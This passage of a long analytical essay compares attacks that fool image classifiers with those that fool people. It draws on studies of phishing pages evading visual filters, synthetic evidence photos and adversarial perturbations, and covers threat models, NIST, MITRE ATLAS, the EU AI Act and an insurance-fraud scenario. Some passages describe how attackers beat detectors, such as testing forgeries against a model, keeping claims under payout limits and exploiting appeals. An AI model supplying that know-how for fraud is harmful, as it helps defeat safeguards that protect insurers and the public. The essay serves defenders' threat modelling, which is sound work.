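| With one of three other changes | Laboratory filter | 50–56% | 44–50% |
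| From the wild | Company's visual filter | 63% | 37% |

Every altered page had already passed a filter, so the last column gives the second factor of the formula directly for those rows. The laboratory filter let through about 2% of unaltered pages, and if people missed 49% of those, only about 1% of unaltered pages would succeed. If an attacker's altered pages all passed the same filter, they would succeed 44–50% of the time with three of the four changes. In practice the filter would stop some altered pages, and the study does not measure the first factor, the share that would pass.

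People probably miss more attacks than this in everyday browsing, because the participants were watching for them. Participants who said they often visited a company's website were slightly worse at judging its pages, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to overconfidence.

### The same photographs before people and models

*Can You Trust What You See?*, the June 2026 study of synthetic legal evidence, reports how often a person and a model miss the same forgery, which none of these other experiments does. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef collected 200 genuine photographs of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as damaged cars, spoiled food and receipts. A language model described each photograph, and six image generators each made one picture from each description. The researchers used all 1,200 synthetic pictures without selecting the best ones.

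In one study, 136 people without forensic training each viewed 20 pictures from a set of 1,400, and four vision-language models viewed the whole set. People correctly identified 65.4% of the synthetic pictures and 64.2% of the genuine ones. The models accepted every genuine photograph but caught fewer synthetic ones than people did, from 32% for GPT-5.1 to 58% for Gemini 3 Flash. The generator used to make the synthetic pictures affected the results more than any other factor.

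| Generator | Synthetic pictures that people caught | That the models caught, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 97.6% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 86.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4% | 40.3% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 14.8% |
| Flux-2-Max | 51.0% | 19.8% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% | 5.9% |

Tan and colleagues compared the majority verdict of the people who saw each picture with that of the models. Both majorities were wrong on 15.2% of the pictures, only the models' on 18.8%, and only the people's on 10.4%. Ignoring ties, the models were therefore wrong on 34.0% in total and the people on 25.6%. If these errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 8.7%.

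The paper's abstract calls the errors "largely uncorrelated", which understates their overlap. The correlation between people and any single model was between 0.26 and 0.34, which was enough here to raise the shared errors from 8.7% to 15.2%. Since the models never rejected a genuine photograph, all of the shared errors concern synthetic pictures. The overlap helps an attacker, because the forgeries that fool the models are somewhat harder for people than the average forgery. People got about 45% of them wrong (15.2 out of 34.0), compared with 35% of all synthetic pictures.

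Pairing a model with a person still works much better than pairing it with a second model. The four models' errors correlated with one another at 0.66 to 0.84, even though the models come from three companies. All four missed the same 38.8% of the synthetic pictures, about four times the share expected if their errors were independent.

The reasons people and models gave help explain why a person adds something to a model's judgment. One synthetic picture showed burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced tomatoes. All four models called it real with high confidence, and GPT-5.1 cited the natural textures and lighting. A participant judged it fake because nobody would serve burnt food with good tomatoes. Experience can also mislead people. They judged 51.3% of the genuine receipts to be fake, often because of creases and warping that real receipts have. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model on receipts,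 classified 90.0% of them correctly.

These results raise a problem for the EINSTEIN Consortium's proposal to accept a program's confident verdicts and send the uncertain ones to a person. The proposal works only if the program is more likely to be right when it is more confident. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time when it rated its confidence 5 out of 7, but only 29% of the time when it rated it 7. People's confidence was a better guide to their accuracy, and they were right 82% of the time at the top of the scale. Morph detectors may well be better calibrated than general vision-language models, but anyone building such a system would need to check this first.

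The study could overstate or understate the present danger. Its four models date from late 2025, and newer ones have done much better at spotting synthetic portraits, so the first factor may have fallen. But nobody made these pictures to get past a detector. An attacker who could test pictures against the model and discard the failures would raise the first factor to 1 for the pictures that remained. The success rate would then depend only on how often the pictures fool people, which is around 45% on the study's figures.

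### Whether fooling one observer makes the other harder to fool

There is patchy evidence that the changes an attacker makes to get past the software make a forgery more suspicious to people. Such a conflict between the two requirements would help defenders.

With synthetic legal evidence, by contrast, the generators whose pictures fooled people most often also fooled the models most often, and the two rankings differed only slightly. A more realistic picture has fewer flaws for either people or models to detect, so the same improvement helps fool both. Similarly, an officer and a face-recognition program both check a morph for resemblance to the traveller, so a closer resemblance helps fool both.

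A morph detector adds a different requirement because it checks for traces of blending, not for a likeness. According to Biometric Update's *EU research projects target face morph attacks threatening border, identity systems*, older morphing methods that line up points on two faces tend to leave obvious faults, while those based on deep learning often leave inconsistencies across the whole picture that the eye can hardly detect. A deep-learning morph could therefore fool an officer but still contain traces that a detector could use. Detectors may lose this advantage, since Kiran Raja of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology reported to the May 2026 workshop that morphs made with diffusion models avoid the flaws of earlier methods and are the hardest to detect.

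Only the phishing study compares how well people detect altered and unaltered forgeries. Typing errors helped a page get past the filter but led most visitors to recognize it as phishing. The other three changes did not measurably increase how often people caught the page. People caught phishing pages from the wild significantly more often than unaltered ones, possibly because the changes that help a page evade a visual filter also make it easier for people to spot. But different criminals made the pages from the wild at a different time, the pages imitated only eight of the 15 brands, and they may have been cruder to begin with.

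The size of a change to the page was a poor guide to whether people would notice it. A new background image alters far more of the screen than a misspelt word, yet only three of the 89 explanations that Yuan and colleagues coded for pages with a changed background mentioned it. For pages with typing errors, 69 of 93 explanations mentioned the errors. Visitors were reading the text, but there is no particular reason for spelling to affect a filter that reads code. An attacker therefore risks alerting people only when the change that defeats the model affects something they check.

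## Whether images altered to fool models also sway people

Typing errors helped a phishing page get past the filter but alerted its visitors. A perturbation computed to fool a classifier might instead push people towards the classifier's wrong answer, even though nobody designed it to affect people. One argument against sharply dividing the two families is based on this possibility. According to this argument, perturbations computed only from models shift people's choices, which they could do only if people and models are sensitive to some of the same image features. The two families would therefore differ in degree, not in kind.

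To show that people share something with a classifier, a perturbation that changes the model's answer from "cat" to "dog" must make people lean towards "dog" more than equally strong noise does. Any strong noise will make people misread some pictures, so errors alone are not evidence of a shared response.

### Brief viewing and the flipped perturbation

Elsayed and colleagues tested this in 2018 with 38 people, using photographs of cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. They altered each photograph with a perturbation intended to make ten classifiers give the other label in its pair. Each pixel value could change by up to 32/255 of its range, which was enough for people to notice. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast random patterns, and the participant pressed one of two buttons to name what it showed. People made mistakes even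 on unaltered photographs shown this way, so a small effect of the perturbation could show up in their accuracy.

People were less accurate on the perturbed photographs, but a perturbation also lowers image quality, which can itself cause mistakes. To separate these effects, Elsayed and colleagues made a control version of each altered photograph by turning the perturbation upside down before adding it. The flipped perturbation changes the pixel values by the same amounts and has nearly the same statistics, but no longer lines up with the photograph. On two classifiers that weren't used to compute the perturbations, the original perturbations succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time, while the flipped ones changed the answer on fewer than 1.5% of images. If people made mistakes only because of the added noise, both versions should have reduced their accuracy equally.

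In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found that people made more errors with the original perturbations than with flipped ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points. Of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs, 22 showed this effect.

However, a flipped control does not rule out that the perturbation misleads people by hiding details. The original perturbation lines up with the animal, so it may cover the parts that distinguish a cat from a dog, while the flipped version covers something less important. Veerabadran and colleagues, including Elsayed, later ran the cat and dog test on 50 people with no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% with the original perturbations and 8.9% with the flipped ones. The team concedes that hidden details could explain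 part of the 2018 effect.

Another condition in the 2018 experiment addresses this gap. Participants sorting cats and dogs sometimes saw another object, such as an airplane, perturbed towards one of the two classes with a budget of 40/255. Both answers were wrong, and hiding parts of an airplane gives people no reason to prefer "dog" to "cat". In all three class pairs, people still chose the class that the perturbation targeted more than half the time. The bias was strongest for spiders and snakes, and it was statistically significant only when people answered quickly. The bias is better evidence of a shared sensitivity than the extra mistakes are, because poor image quality cannot easily explain it.

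Elsayed and colleagues added a first layer to each classifier, based on measurements from macaques, that blurred the picture roughly as the eye does. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, object that this builds facts about biological vision into the attack. The objection turned out to matter little, because Veerabadran and colleagues also used such a layer and could not detect a reliable increase in the effect on people from adding it.

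### Guessing what the machine answered

Zhou and Firestone showed 1,800 people, recruited online, images that other researchers had made only to fool models. The images included the evolved patterns of Nguyen and colleagues, perturbed handwritten digits, photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and computer-generated solid objects with misleading textures. In most of the experiments, they told participants that a machine had named each picture, sometimes surprisingly, and asked them to guess the name. When participants chose between the machine's label for an evolved pattern and a random label, they picked the machine's label 74% of the time.

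However, someone can work out that a classifier would call a round golden blob a "bagel" without being fooled into believing it is one. Zhou and Firestone draw a similar distinction, noting that a cloud can look like a dog without looking to be one. Neither their participants nor a classifier that has to choose a label could express that difference. One experiment left the machine out of the instructions and asked only "What is this?", with similar results, but participants still had to choose from 48 labels.

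People also matched the machine on only a small share of the images. In the version with 48 labels where people guessed the machine's answer, the average participant matched it on 10.1% of the images, compared with 2.1% expected by chance, and nobody matched it on half. Zhou and Firestone reported that 88% of participants agreed with the machine at above-chance rates. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) points out that this figure included everyone who matched the machine on at least two of the 48 images, and half of those who matched it on exactly one. By this measure, about 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing with the machine.

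Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments to explain the remaining agreement. One evolved pattern contains a fluorescent orange curve, and a classifier labels the pattern a volcano with over 99% confidence. A person choosing between "volcano" and three random labels can get the answer from the colour alone. The researchers therefore gave some participants alternatives that fitted the visible features equally well, such as "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" for this image. Across ten such images, people agreed with the classifier 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random. With the competing alternatives, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance.

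How often people agreed with the classifier also depended on which images were used. For ten classes, Dujmović and colleagues selected the evolved image that people had rated most like the class and the one they had rated least like it. Agreement was well above chance for the first set and below chance for the second, although the classifier was equally confident about both. They also made new images resembling television static, and people's answers were at chance for all of them. Choosing images that ten networks largely agreed on did not raise human agreement either. Two networks gave these images the same label over 90% of the time, but a network and a person choosing among competing labels matched only about 10% of the time.

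Despite this criticism, people and classifiers do share some sensitivity, since both respond to colours and curves. But those features let people narrow an image down to a group of possible classes, whereas the classifier assigns it one class out of 1,000 with near certainty. Most of these images also had no original object to compete with the perturbation, so they are poor evidence about faint changes to ordinary photographs. Zhou and Firestone themselves doubt that people could detect the "gibbon" in a famous panda photograph that a classifier mislabels after a minute perturbation.

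### Small changes and unlimited time

To test faint changes, Veerabadran and colleagues used a task that people could not answer just by recognizing the original object. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, though both could plainly show a vase of flowers. The pair stayed on the screen until the participant chose. The maximum change to each pixel ranged from 2/255 to 16/255, which includes the 8/255 common in research on attacks.

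They ran this task in three forms because each form has a weakness that another avoids. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the share of choices that matched the models' prediction, averaged over budgets. Chance is 50%.

| The two versions of the photograph | Participants | Choices as predicted | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One perturbed to look more like its true class to a model, one less | 389 | 53–55% | The perturbation may just sharpen or blur the object |
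| One perturbed towards a different class, one with the same perturbation mirrored left to right | 396 | 55–57% | One version may look more distorted |
| One perturbed towards a different class, one towards a third class | 389 | 55–57% | People may interpret an odd question in different ways |

The mirrored perturbation is a stricter control than the upside-down one used in 2018, because the left and right halves of a photograph tend to resemble each other more than the top and bottom do. A separate test confirmed that the unmirrored versions still looked more distorted than the mirrored ones, but that this difference did not explain people's choices.

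The task with two target classes gives the most convincing result. Participants saw the same kind of image pair under two questions, for example which version looked more like a cat and which looked more like a truck. Their choices changed with the question, in the direction the models predicted, whereas someone who always preferred the sharper or cleaner version would have chosen the same picture both times. The odd questions could have added noise to the answers, but it is hard to see how they could have produced this pattern.

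The effect on people is tiny at the smallest budget, which lets each pixel value move by at most two steps. In this last form of the task, people made the predicted choice 52% of the time, while a classifier that was not used to compute the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time. If the perturbation decided some choices outright and the rest were coin tosses, it decided about 4% of the people's choices and 71% of the classifier's. Inattentive participants pull the human figure towards 50%, but Veerabadran and colleagues consider this a minor factor.

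In *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, Elsayed and Mozer (2024) write that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily and still saw the original object clearly. When asked to identify altered pictures shown one at a time, participants made relatively few errors, even with a perturbation of 16/255. The perturbation could influence a choice between two almost identical pictures, but it rarely changed what people thought they saw.

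Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the bias to statistical regularities in natural images that both people and networks pick up. Their evidence is that perturbations from two very different kinds of network biased people. Convolutional networks, whose design was partly inspired by the visual cortex, pass small filters across the picture. Self-attention networks compare every part of the picture with every other part, which the visual cortex does not do. If the bias depended on a network's similarity to the brain, the convolutional networks' perturbations should have had the stronger effect. But in a direct comparison, 396 people more often chose the pictures made with self-attention networks as looking more like the target class.

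Those pictures also had more edges in their perturbations, and people tended to prefer the picture with the stronger edges, though the correlation was weak (0.16). The shared sensitivity may therefore be partly a response to faint outlines. The biases of people and of an independent classifier on the same images were also only weakly correlated (0.13 to 0.29 across the three forms of the task), so a model poorly predicts which particular pictures will sway people.

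### Perturbations from networks trained to resist attacks

Perturbations have much larger effects on people when they are generated using a network that has undergone adversarial training. In this process, engineers attack a network while they train it and teach it the correct labels for the altered images. The network then no longer responds to many of the faint patterns that fool an ordinary one, so an attacker has to find other kinds of changes.

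Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested whether such changes also work on people. Online participants saw one picture for 200 milliseconds, with no masking pattern after it, and chose among nine kinds of animal. The perturbations had an L2 budget of up to 30. On the usual pixel scale from 0 to 1, spreading that budget evenly over the 150,528 values in each picture would change every value by about 20 steps out of 255. That is somewhat more than the largest budget Veerabadran and colleagues used in the paired task.

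At the full budget, about 90% of answers no longer named the animal in the original photograph. When the perturbation targeted a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time after correction for careless answers, compared with about 11% expected by chance. The method also worked on ordinary pictures from the internet and social media, with a rate of 55%.

Two comparisons in the experiment serve as controls, as a flipped perturbation does. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect on people, so the amount of change cannot explain the result. Blending the photograph with a picture of the target animal, within the same limit on the size of the change, didn't work either. The successful perturbations therefore changed how people classified a picture much more efficiently than mixing in part of another one.

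The ordinary network's failure seems to contradict Veerabadran and colleagues, who used ordinary networks to bias people's choices with far smaller perturbations. The difference in tasks probably explains most of the discrepancy. A person naming the animal in a single picture can rely on the original object, which doesn't help when comparing two versions of the same picture. Veerabadran and colleagues also computed each perturbation against several networks at once and made it robust to rotation, rescaling and shifting, which may have favoured features that people can use.

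People were still harder to sway than machines. They needed perturbations about twice as strong to be disrupted as much as a second network with the same adversarial training. Networks trained against an L2 budget of 3 produced perturbations that disrupted people more than those from networks trained against budgets of 1 or 10, so a larger budget did not always make the perturbations more effective on people.

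It is less clear that these people were mistaken. Gaziv and colleagues count an answer as an error if it differs from the original photograph's label. But when they aimed a perturbation at two animals at once, they found that the resulting picture often combined recognisable features of both. A participant who answers "cat" may be correctly reporting cat-like features that the perturbation added, which brings back the problem of the reference answer. The participants also could not say that a picture looked like a dog with something wrong with it.

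Limited viewing time is a smaller concern here than in the 2018 experiment, because the disruption was largely the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds. Still, unlike someone reading a news post, participants in these tests could not study a picture for as long as they liked.

### Ambiguous digits and signals in the brain

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to fit images to particular people. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, they used a diffusion model to generate handwritten digits on which classifiers were undecided or disagreed, such as a shape that one classified as a 3 and another as a 7. After exclusions, the data covered 116,715 trials in which 246 people judged 19,943 of these images. For close to 80% of the images, at least 80% of the answers were one of the two intended digits, but for many of these images nearly everyone chose the same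 digit.

Before further training, the classifiers were bad at predicting which images people would disagree about. For one classifier, VGG, the correlation between its uncertainty about an image and people's disagreement was only 0.08. It rose to 0.74 after Wei and colleagues trained VGG further on people's answers. A method that relies on this training no longer uses perturbations "computed only from models", because it first needs data about people.

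The researchers then adjusted a separate model to each of 18 people, who had each judged about 500 digits, and generated new images meant to make two particular people give different answers. The personal data helped a little. Compared with the general collection, the share of trials in which the two people split between the intended digits rose by about 3 percentage points. Among those splits, the share in which each person gave the answer intended for them rose by about 12%. But these digits have no original or correct label, so a person who reads one as a 3 has not been fooled.

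In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues looked for an effect in the brain instead of in people's answers. They worked with three macaques that had electrodes in the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. On the first day, they recorded responses to natural images, typically at ten sites, and fitted an adversarially trained network to those responses. Overnight, they used the network to compute image perturbations meant to change activity at chosen sites but not at the others. On the second day, they showed the monkeys the original and altered images.

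The perturbations moved activity in the intended direction by an average of 2.7 standard deviations. The normal range, from the weakest to the strongest responses, is roughly four standard deviations. Unintended changes were considerably smaller. The altered pictures looked nearly the same as the originals to the researchers.

This is a striking degree of control, but the experiment did not test whether the monkeys perceived anything differently or would have behaved differently. Gaziv and colleagues leave that to future work and suggest that many different states of this region may correspond to the same perception. If so, a perturbation could greatly change neural activity without producing even the slight bias found in the paired task. The method also needs implanted electrodes and recordings from the individual it targets.

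### A bias, a changed judgement and a usable attack

The claim that perturbations "sway people" can mean that they slightly bias choices, that they change what a person judges a picture to show, or that somebody could use them to deceive people. The evidence for a slight bias is good. It appeared with both brief and unlimited viewing, in a task where both answers were wrong, and in one where people gave different answers about the same kind of image pair when asked different questions. Overlapping teams did much of this work, but their control conditions address the obvious alternative explanations.

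Perturbations can also change a person's judgement, but under narrower conditions. Perturbations made using ordinary networks changed judgements in a small share of trials, when the alterations were large and mostly when people had less than a tenth of a second to look. Perturbations made using adversarially trained networks worked most of the time, but participants had under a second to look and chose from a fixed list of answers, and some may have been describing the altered picture accurately.

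None of these experiments demonstrates a usable attack on people, because the researchers didn't measure whether viewers came to believe anything false that would help an attacker. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that someone could alter a politician's photograph to make the politician seem unusually untrustworthy. Veerabadran and colleagues add that an effect too weak to matter for one viewer might be reliable across a population, and that software could produce such images in very large numbers. They also acknowledge that nobody knows whether a perturbation can target a quality like trustworthiness rather than a physical category like "cat".

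The population argument also depends on the task. If a million people each chose between two versions of a photograph and 52% chose the one the attacker wanted, the attacker would gain 20,000 choices over an even split. But voters see one picture, usually with a name and a caption, rather than two versions to compare. People who saw a single altered picture mostly named it correctly, so a false caption would be a better way to damage a politician than altering the picture this way.

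The argument that the two families of attack differ only in degree has largely true premises. Perturbations made to fool models do shift people's choices, and the best available explanation is that people and models are sensitive to some of the same image features. But the conclusion does not follow. People and models may differ only in degree in how easily the same change affects them, but the families are defined by whose error the attacker needs. Suppose a perturbation turned "dog" into "cat" equally well for people and classifiers. An attacker using it to get a picture past an automated filter would still need only the filter to err, and one using it to mislead a buyer would need only the buyer to err.

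## Stating the target in a threat model

A picture alone does not show whom the attacker wants to fool, so defenders have to decide whom they are protecting and write it down. Security engineers do this in a threat model, a description of the attacker they expect.

A threat model normally has four fields. The attacker's goal is the result they want, such as a payment, and the error that would produce it. Their knowledge is what they know about the person or system that reads the image, such as a network's parameters or a passport office's routine. Their access is what they can submit, how often, and what answer they get back. Their limits are what they cannot do or risk, such as changing a pixel by more than ε or making a clerk suspicious.

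Research on classifiers rarely needs a separate field for the observer, because the observer is the model f in the formula. In real use, several observers may see an image. The most important is the person or program whose decision triggers a payment or opens a gate. The attacker does not have to fool an employee who first sees the image a week after a program approved it. But that employee may still raise the alarm, so the threat model should also list everyone else who sees the image.

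The threat model should also record how long human observers look at each image. A moderator who spends two seconds on each upload is a different observer from a court expert who has a week, even if they are equally skilled.

Comparison material is anything the observer can check the image against, such as an earlier passport photograph. This entry determines whether a perturbation budget is relevant to a human observer. The budget limits the distance between the altered image and the original, but a viewer who has only the altered image cannot see that distance and can only judge whether the image looks odd by itself.

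The last entry is who can appeal or correct the decision, and how soon. A payment the victim can reclaim next month is worth less to an attacker than one the victim can never recover. But an appeal can also help the attacker by giving them a second try with a different observer.

### Five limits on the attacker

In 2018, most research on defences assumed an attacker who is given an image and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that this was an abstract game with little connection to any particular security problem. Real attackers usually choose their own image and only need it to achieve their goal. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a realistic case in which the altered image had to be indistinguishable from the original, but found no compelling one. Going unnoticed for longer often helps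 an attacker, but the attack can succeed without it.

For example, someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it over, which takes no optimisation.

Gilmer and colleagues proposed five classes of limit, from the strictest to no limit at all. The table adds what each class implies about the people who see the image.

| Limit | What the attacker may submit | What it implies about people | Example |
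|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given image, changed so little that nobody can tell it from the original | Somebody might compare the two | The school bus that a classifier labels "ostrich" |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given image, changed in any way that keeps its content | Somebody still has to recognise the content | A pirated film, cropped and recoloured to get past a copyright filter |
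| Non-suspicious input | Any image that looks like a real input | Somebody looks and must not become suspicious | A forged photograph that a clerk will also see |
| Content-constrained input | Any image that carries the required content | Somebody has to receive the content, even if it looks odd | An advertisement that an ad blocker misses |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | Nobody who looks can interfere | A pattern held up to the camera of a stolen phone |

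The five classes describe attacks on models, but four of them also depend on a person. The classes differ mostly in what that person must see or fail to notice, so choosing one partly answers the question of who else sees the image.

Gilmer and colleagues asked anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons to describe, even if only in outline, at least one realistic attacker to whom those rules apply. They did not ask researchers to give up abstract games altogether.

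The usual reply is that small perturbations remain a useful test of the model. Let A(S) be the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly when the attacker may make any change in the set S. If a stronger attacker can make all of those changes and others besides, their set S′ contains S, and

A(S′) ≤ A(S).

A model with 0% accuracy at a budget of 8/255 will do no better against someone who can upload any file. A numerical budget also makes the test exact and easy to repeat, whereas "non-suspicious" has no formula, and testing it properly takes a panel of people.

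The inequality only works in one direction, though, so high accuracy against small changes does not imply high accuracy against patches. The inequality also fails for an attacker who cannot make the small changes. Somebody who holds a printed pattern up to a camera does not control individual pixel values, so S is not contained in what they can do, and the model may resist them better than its score suggests. The reply justifies the small perturbation as a measurement, which is compatible with Gilmer and colleagues' complaint that it describes few real attackers.

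### What official schemes record about people

NIST deals with the two families in separate reports. Its report on attacks on models, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), is meant to give people who assess the security of AI systems a common vocabulary. The OECD's summary of the taxonomy, an entry in a database of AI policies (*Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2026), lists its main headings as the type of machine-learning method, the stage of the life cycle at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. These are close to the standard fields of a threat model. There is no separate heading for the people who see the input, so an engineer who used only these headings could easily fail to record whether an employee also looks at the image.

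The other report, AI 100-4, is Chandra, Dunietz and colleagues' *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024). It covers ways to record where content came from, watermark it and detect whether it is synthetic. Baker McKenzie's *AI Safety Institute releases its first synthetic content guidance report* (2025) cites an executive order by President Biden, since revoked by President Trump, that defined synthetic content as information that has been "significantly altered or generated by algorithms, including by AI".

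This definition depends on how the content was made, not whether it deceives anyone. It therefore includes a synthetic portrait with an honest caption and excludes the Maryland photograph, whose caption is false. The altered school bus is harder to classify because, although an algorithm altered the photograph, whether it did so "significantly" depends on whether the standard is the change's effect on a person or on the classifier.

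*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes ATLAS, a catalogue maintained by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, as a knowledge base of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI, along with countermeasures. A tactic is what the attacker is trying to achieve at some stage, and a technique is a way of achieving it. The catalogue's 2026.07 release, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), has 16 tactics, none of which aims to make a person believe something false. The definitions of 14 refer to AI systems or models, or to the software and data around them, and the other two concern stolen passwords and higher permissions on a network.

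The catalogue does include a technique that can target people. According to PromptRiskDB, which reproduces entries from the catalogue, attackers may use "Generate Deepfakes" to impersonate someone in a phishing attempt or to get past a biometric identity check. The entry belongs to the tactic "AI Attack Staging", which MITRE defines as preparing an attack on the target AI model. That definition fits the identity check but not a forged video that persuades an employee to hand over a password, because that attack doesn't need to fool a model.

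For attacks on models, MITRE's ATLAS catalogue separates method from target better than the names of the two families do. Its *Evade AI Model* technique covers both computed adversarial data and deepfakes that fool a model expecting authentic data, so a deepfake can be classified as an attack on a machine.

### Two duties in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has separate duties that correspond closely to the two families. The first, set out on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change what the systems do. Where appropriate, this includes measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which is almost a definition of a machine-centric attack. An earlier paragraph of the article covers errors and faults that can occur without an attacker. *Robustness and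 Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal and technical analysis, similarly distinguishes adversarial from non-adversarial causes of unexpected output.

Article 50 covers synthetic media. According to the law firm Covington, the Act defines a deepfake partly as content that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful", so the observer is explicitly a person. Covington also reports that, under the draft guidelines on the article, an intention to deceive is irrelevant. An editor who prints a realistic generated picture of a real event may therefore have to label it, even without attacking anyone. By contrast, DARPA's programme and the monograph by Yao and colleagues both start from an attacker.

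Article 15 applies to the company whose system an attacker might target, whereas Article 50 applies to the supply of deceptive material. Under Article 50, the provider of a generator must put machine-readable marks in its output, and a deployer (a person or organisation that uses the generator) must visibly label deepfakes. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, notes that someone who uses AI for a personal, non-professional activity is not a deployer. According to William Fry's *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations*, a website that only passes on other people's content is not a deployer either, although the guidelines encourage such sites to preserve any marks.

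The European Union postponed the duties for high-risk systems in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the shorter delay for marking.

| Duty | Observer | Who must act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 15, stand-alone high-risk systems | The AI model | The system's provider | 2 December 2027 |
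| Article 15, high-risk systems in regulated products | The AI model | The system's provider | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 50, machine-readable marks from new generators | Software that reads the marks | The generator's provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 50, the same marks from generators on the market before August 2026 | Software that reads the marks | The generator's provider | 2 December 2026 |
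| Article 50, visible labels on deepfakes | A person | The deployer | 2 August 2026 |

In October 2026, deployers already have to label deepfakes, but the duty to resist adversarial examples is more than a year away. Even then, a provider that lawfully put a type of high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that type without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design.

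The two articles leave several gaps. The Maryland photograph needs no label if a person wrote the false caption, because no AI system made the photograph or the caption. Article 15 does not protect models outside the high-risk categories, however easy they are to fool. A dual-target attack can concern both articles, but neither requires anyone to measure how often a model and the person working with it miss the same forgery. Article 50 also relies on whoever made the picture to label it, and an attacker has good reason not to.

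### Photographs sent with an insurance claim

Suppose a car insurer takes claims through an app. A program analyses the customer's photographs, estimates the cost of repair and checks for signs of forgery. It automatically pays the claims it accepts, up to €1,000. Larger claims that the program accepts also need an adjuster's approval. Claims that arrive by post go straight to an adjuster. An attacker wants money for damage that their car does not have.

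| Field | €900 through the app | €4,000 by post | €4,000 through the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The program | The adjuster | The program, then the adjuster |
| Error the attacker needs | The program accepts the damage | The adjuster believes in the damage | Both, on the same photographs |
| Useful knowledge | How the program or a similar model responds to images | What adjusters check and what real damage looks like | Both kinds |
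| Access | Repeated small claims, perhaps a copy of the same software | One letter, perhaps a telephone call | One upload, perhaps a copy of the software |
| Limit on the image | Unconstrained, unless somebody checks later | Non-suspicious | Non-suspicious, and able to pass the program |
| Who else sees it | Perhaps an auditor | Perhaps a repair shop | Perhaps an auditor or a repair shop |
| Human viewing time | None before payment | Minutes | Minutes, after the program has accepted it |
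| Comparison material | Earlier photographs on file | The file, the accident report, the car | The file, the accident report, the car |
| Correction | A later audit and a demand for repayment | An inspection before payment | An inspection before payment, or a later audit |

The attacker could send the same forged photograph in all three cases. The sum and the channel determine whom it has to fool, and the attacker picks both. An attacker who doubts the forgery would convince an adjuster can claim €900 instead of €4,000, or spread the larger sum over several small claims. The insurer's payment limit therefore helps determine which family an attack belongs to.

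A perturbation budget would be a poor limit here. The claimant supplies the photograph, so the insurer has no original to compare it with and cannot see how much it was changed. The car itself is a better check than an original would be, and the adjuster can ask to see it or request another picture from a different angle.

The reference answer is also a fact about the car, namely whether it has the damage. This is separate from whether a camera took the photograph. An attacker could send a genuine picture of a dent in someone else's car of the same model and colour. A detector that looks for AI-generated images would correctly pass it, and the insurer would still lose money. A threat model that defines the attacker's goal as "submit a synthetic image" would not cover this attack.

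For the €900 claim, the attacker might send a pattern that no person would take for a car, since no person looks at it. Suppose the insurer then has an adjuster check one small claim in ten, chosen at random. A pattern that always fools the program but never a person would still succeed nine times out of ten, but an attacker who keeps claiming is more likely than not to meet a check within seven claims (1 − 0.9⁷ is about 52%). An attacker who wants to make only one claim can accept the 10% risk, but one who wants a steady income needs pictures that would also satisfy an adjuster, which moves the attack from the unconstrained class to the non-suspicious one.

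Appeals change the calculation more. Take the figures used earlier for a detector and a claims handler, in which the program and the adjuster each miss 60 of 100 forgeries and their errors are independent. If both must accept a claim, 36 forgeries succeed. Now suppose that a customer whose small claim the program rejects can ask an adjuster to decide instead. The program lets 60 forgeries through, the attacker appeals against the other 40 rejections, and the adjuster accepts 24 of those. In total, 84 succeed. In general,

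P(at least one errs) = a + b − P(both err),

where a and b are the two miss rates. Shared blind spots now have the opposite effect. A correlation of 0.3 between the errors, which helps the attacker when both observers must accept, lowers the number of successful forgeries from 84 to about 77 when either can.

The 84 is probably too high, because an adjuster who knows that the program rejected the claim may look more carefully. The insurer also has a good reason to allow appeals. If the program wrongly rejects 5 of 100 genuine claims and the adjuster would wrongly reject 20, with errors again independent, appeals reduce the number of honest customers who go unpaid from 5 to 1. A threat model that left out the right of appeal would describe the €900 claim as an attack on the program alone and omit the attacker's second chance, with the adjuster.

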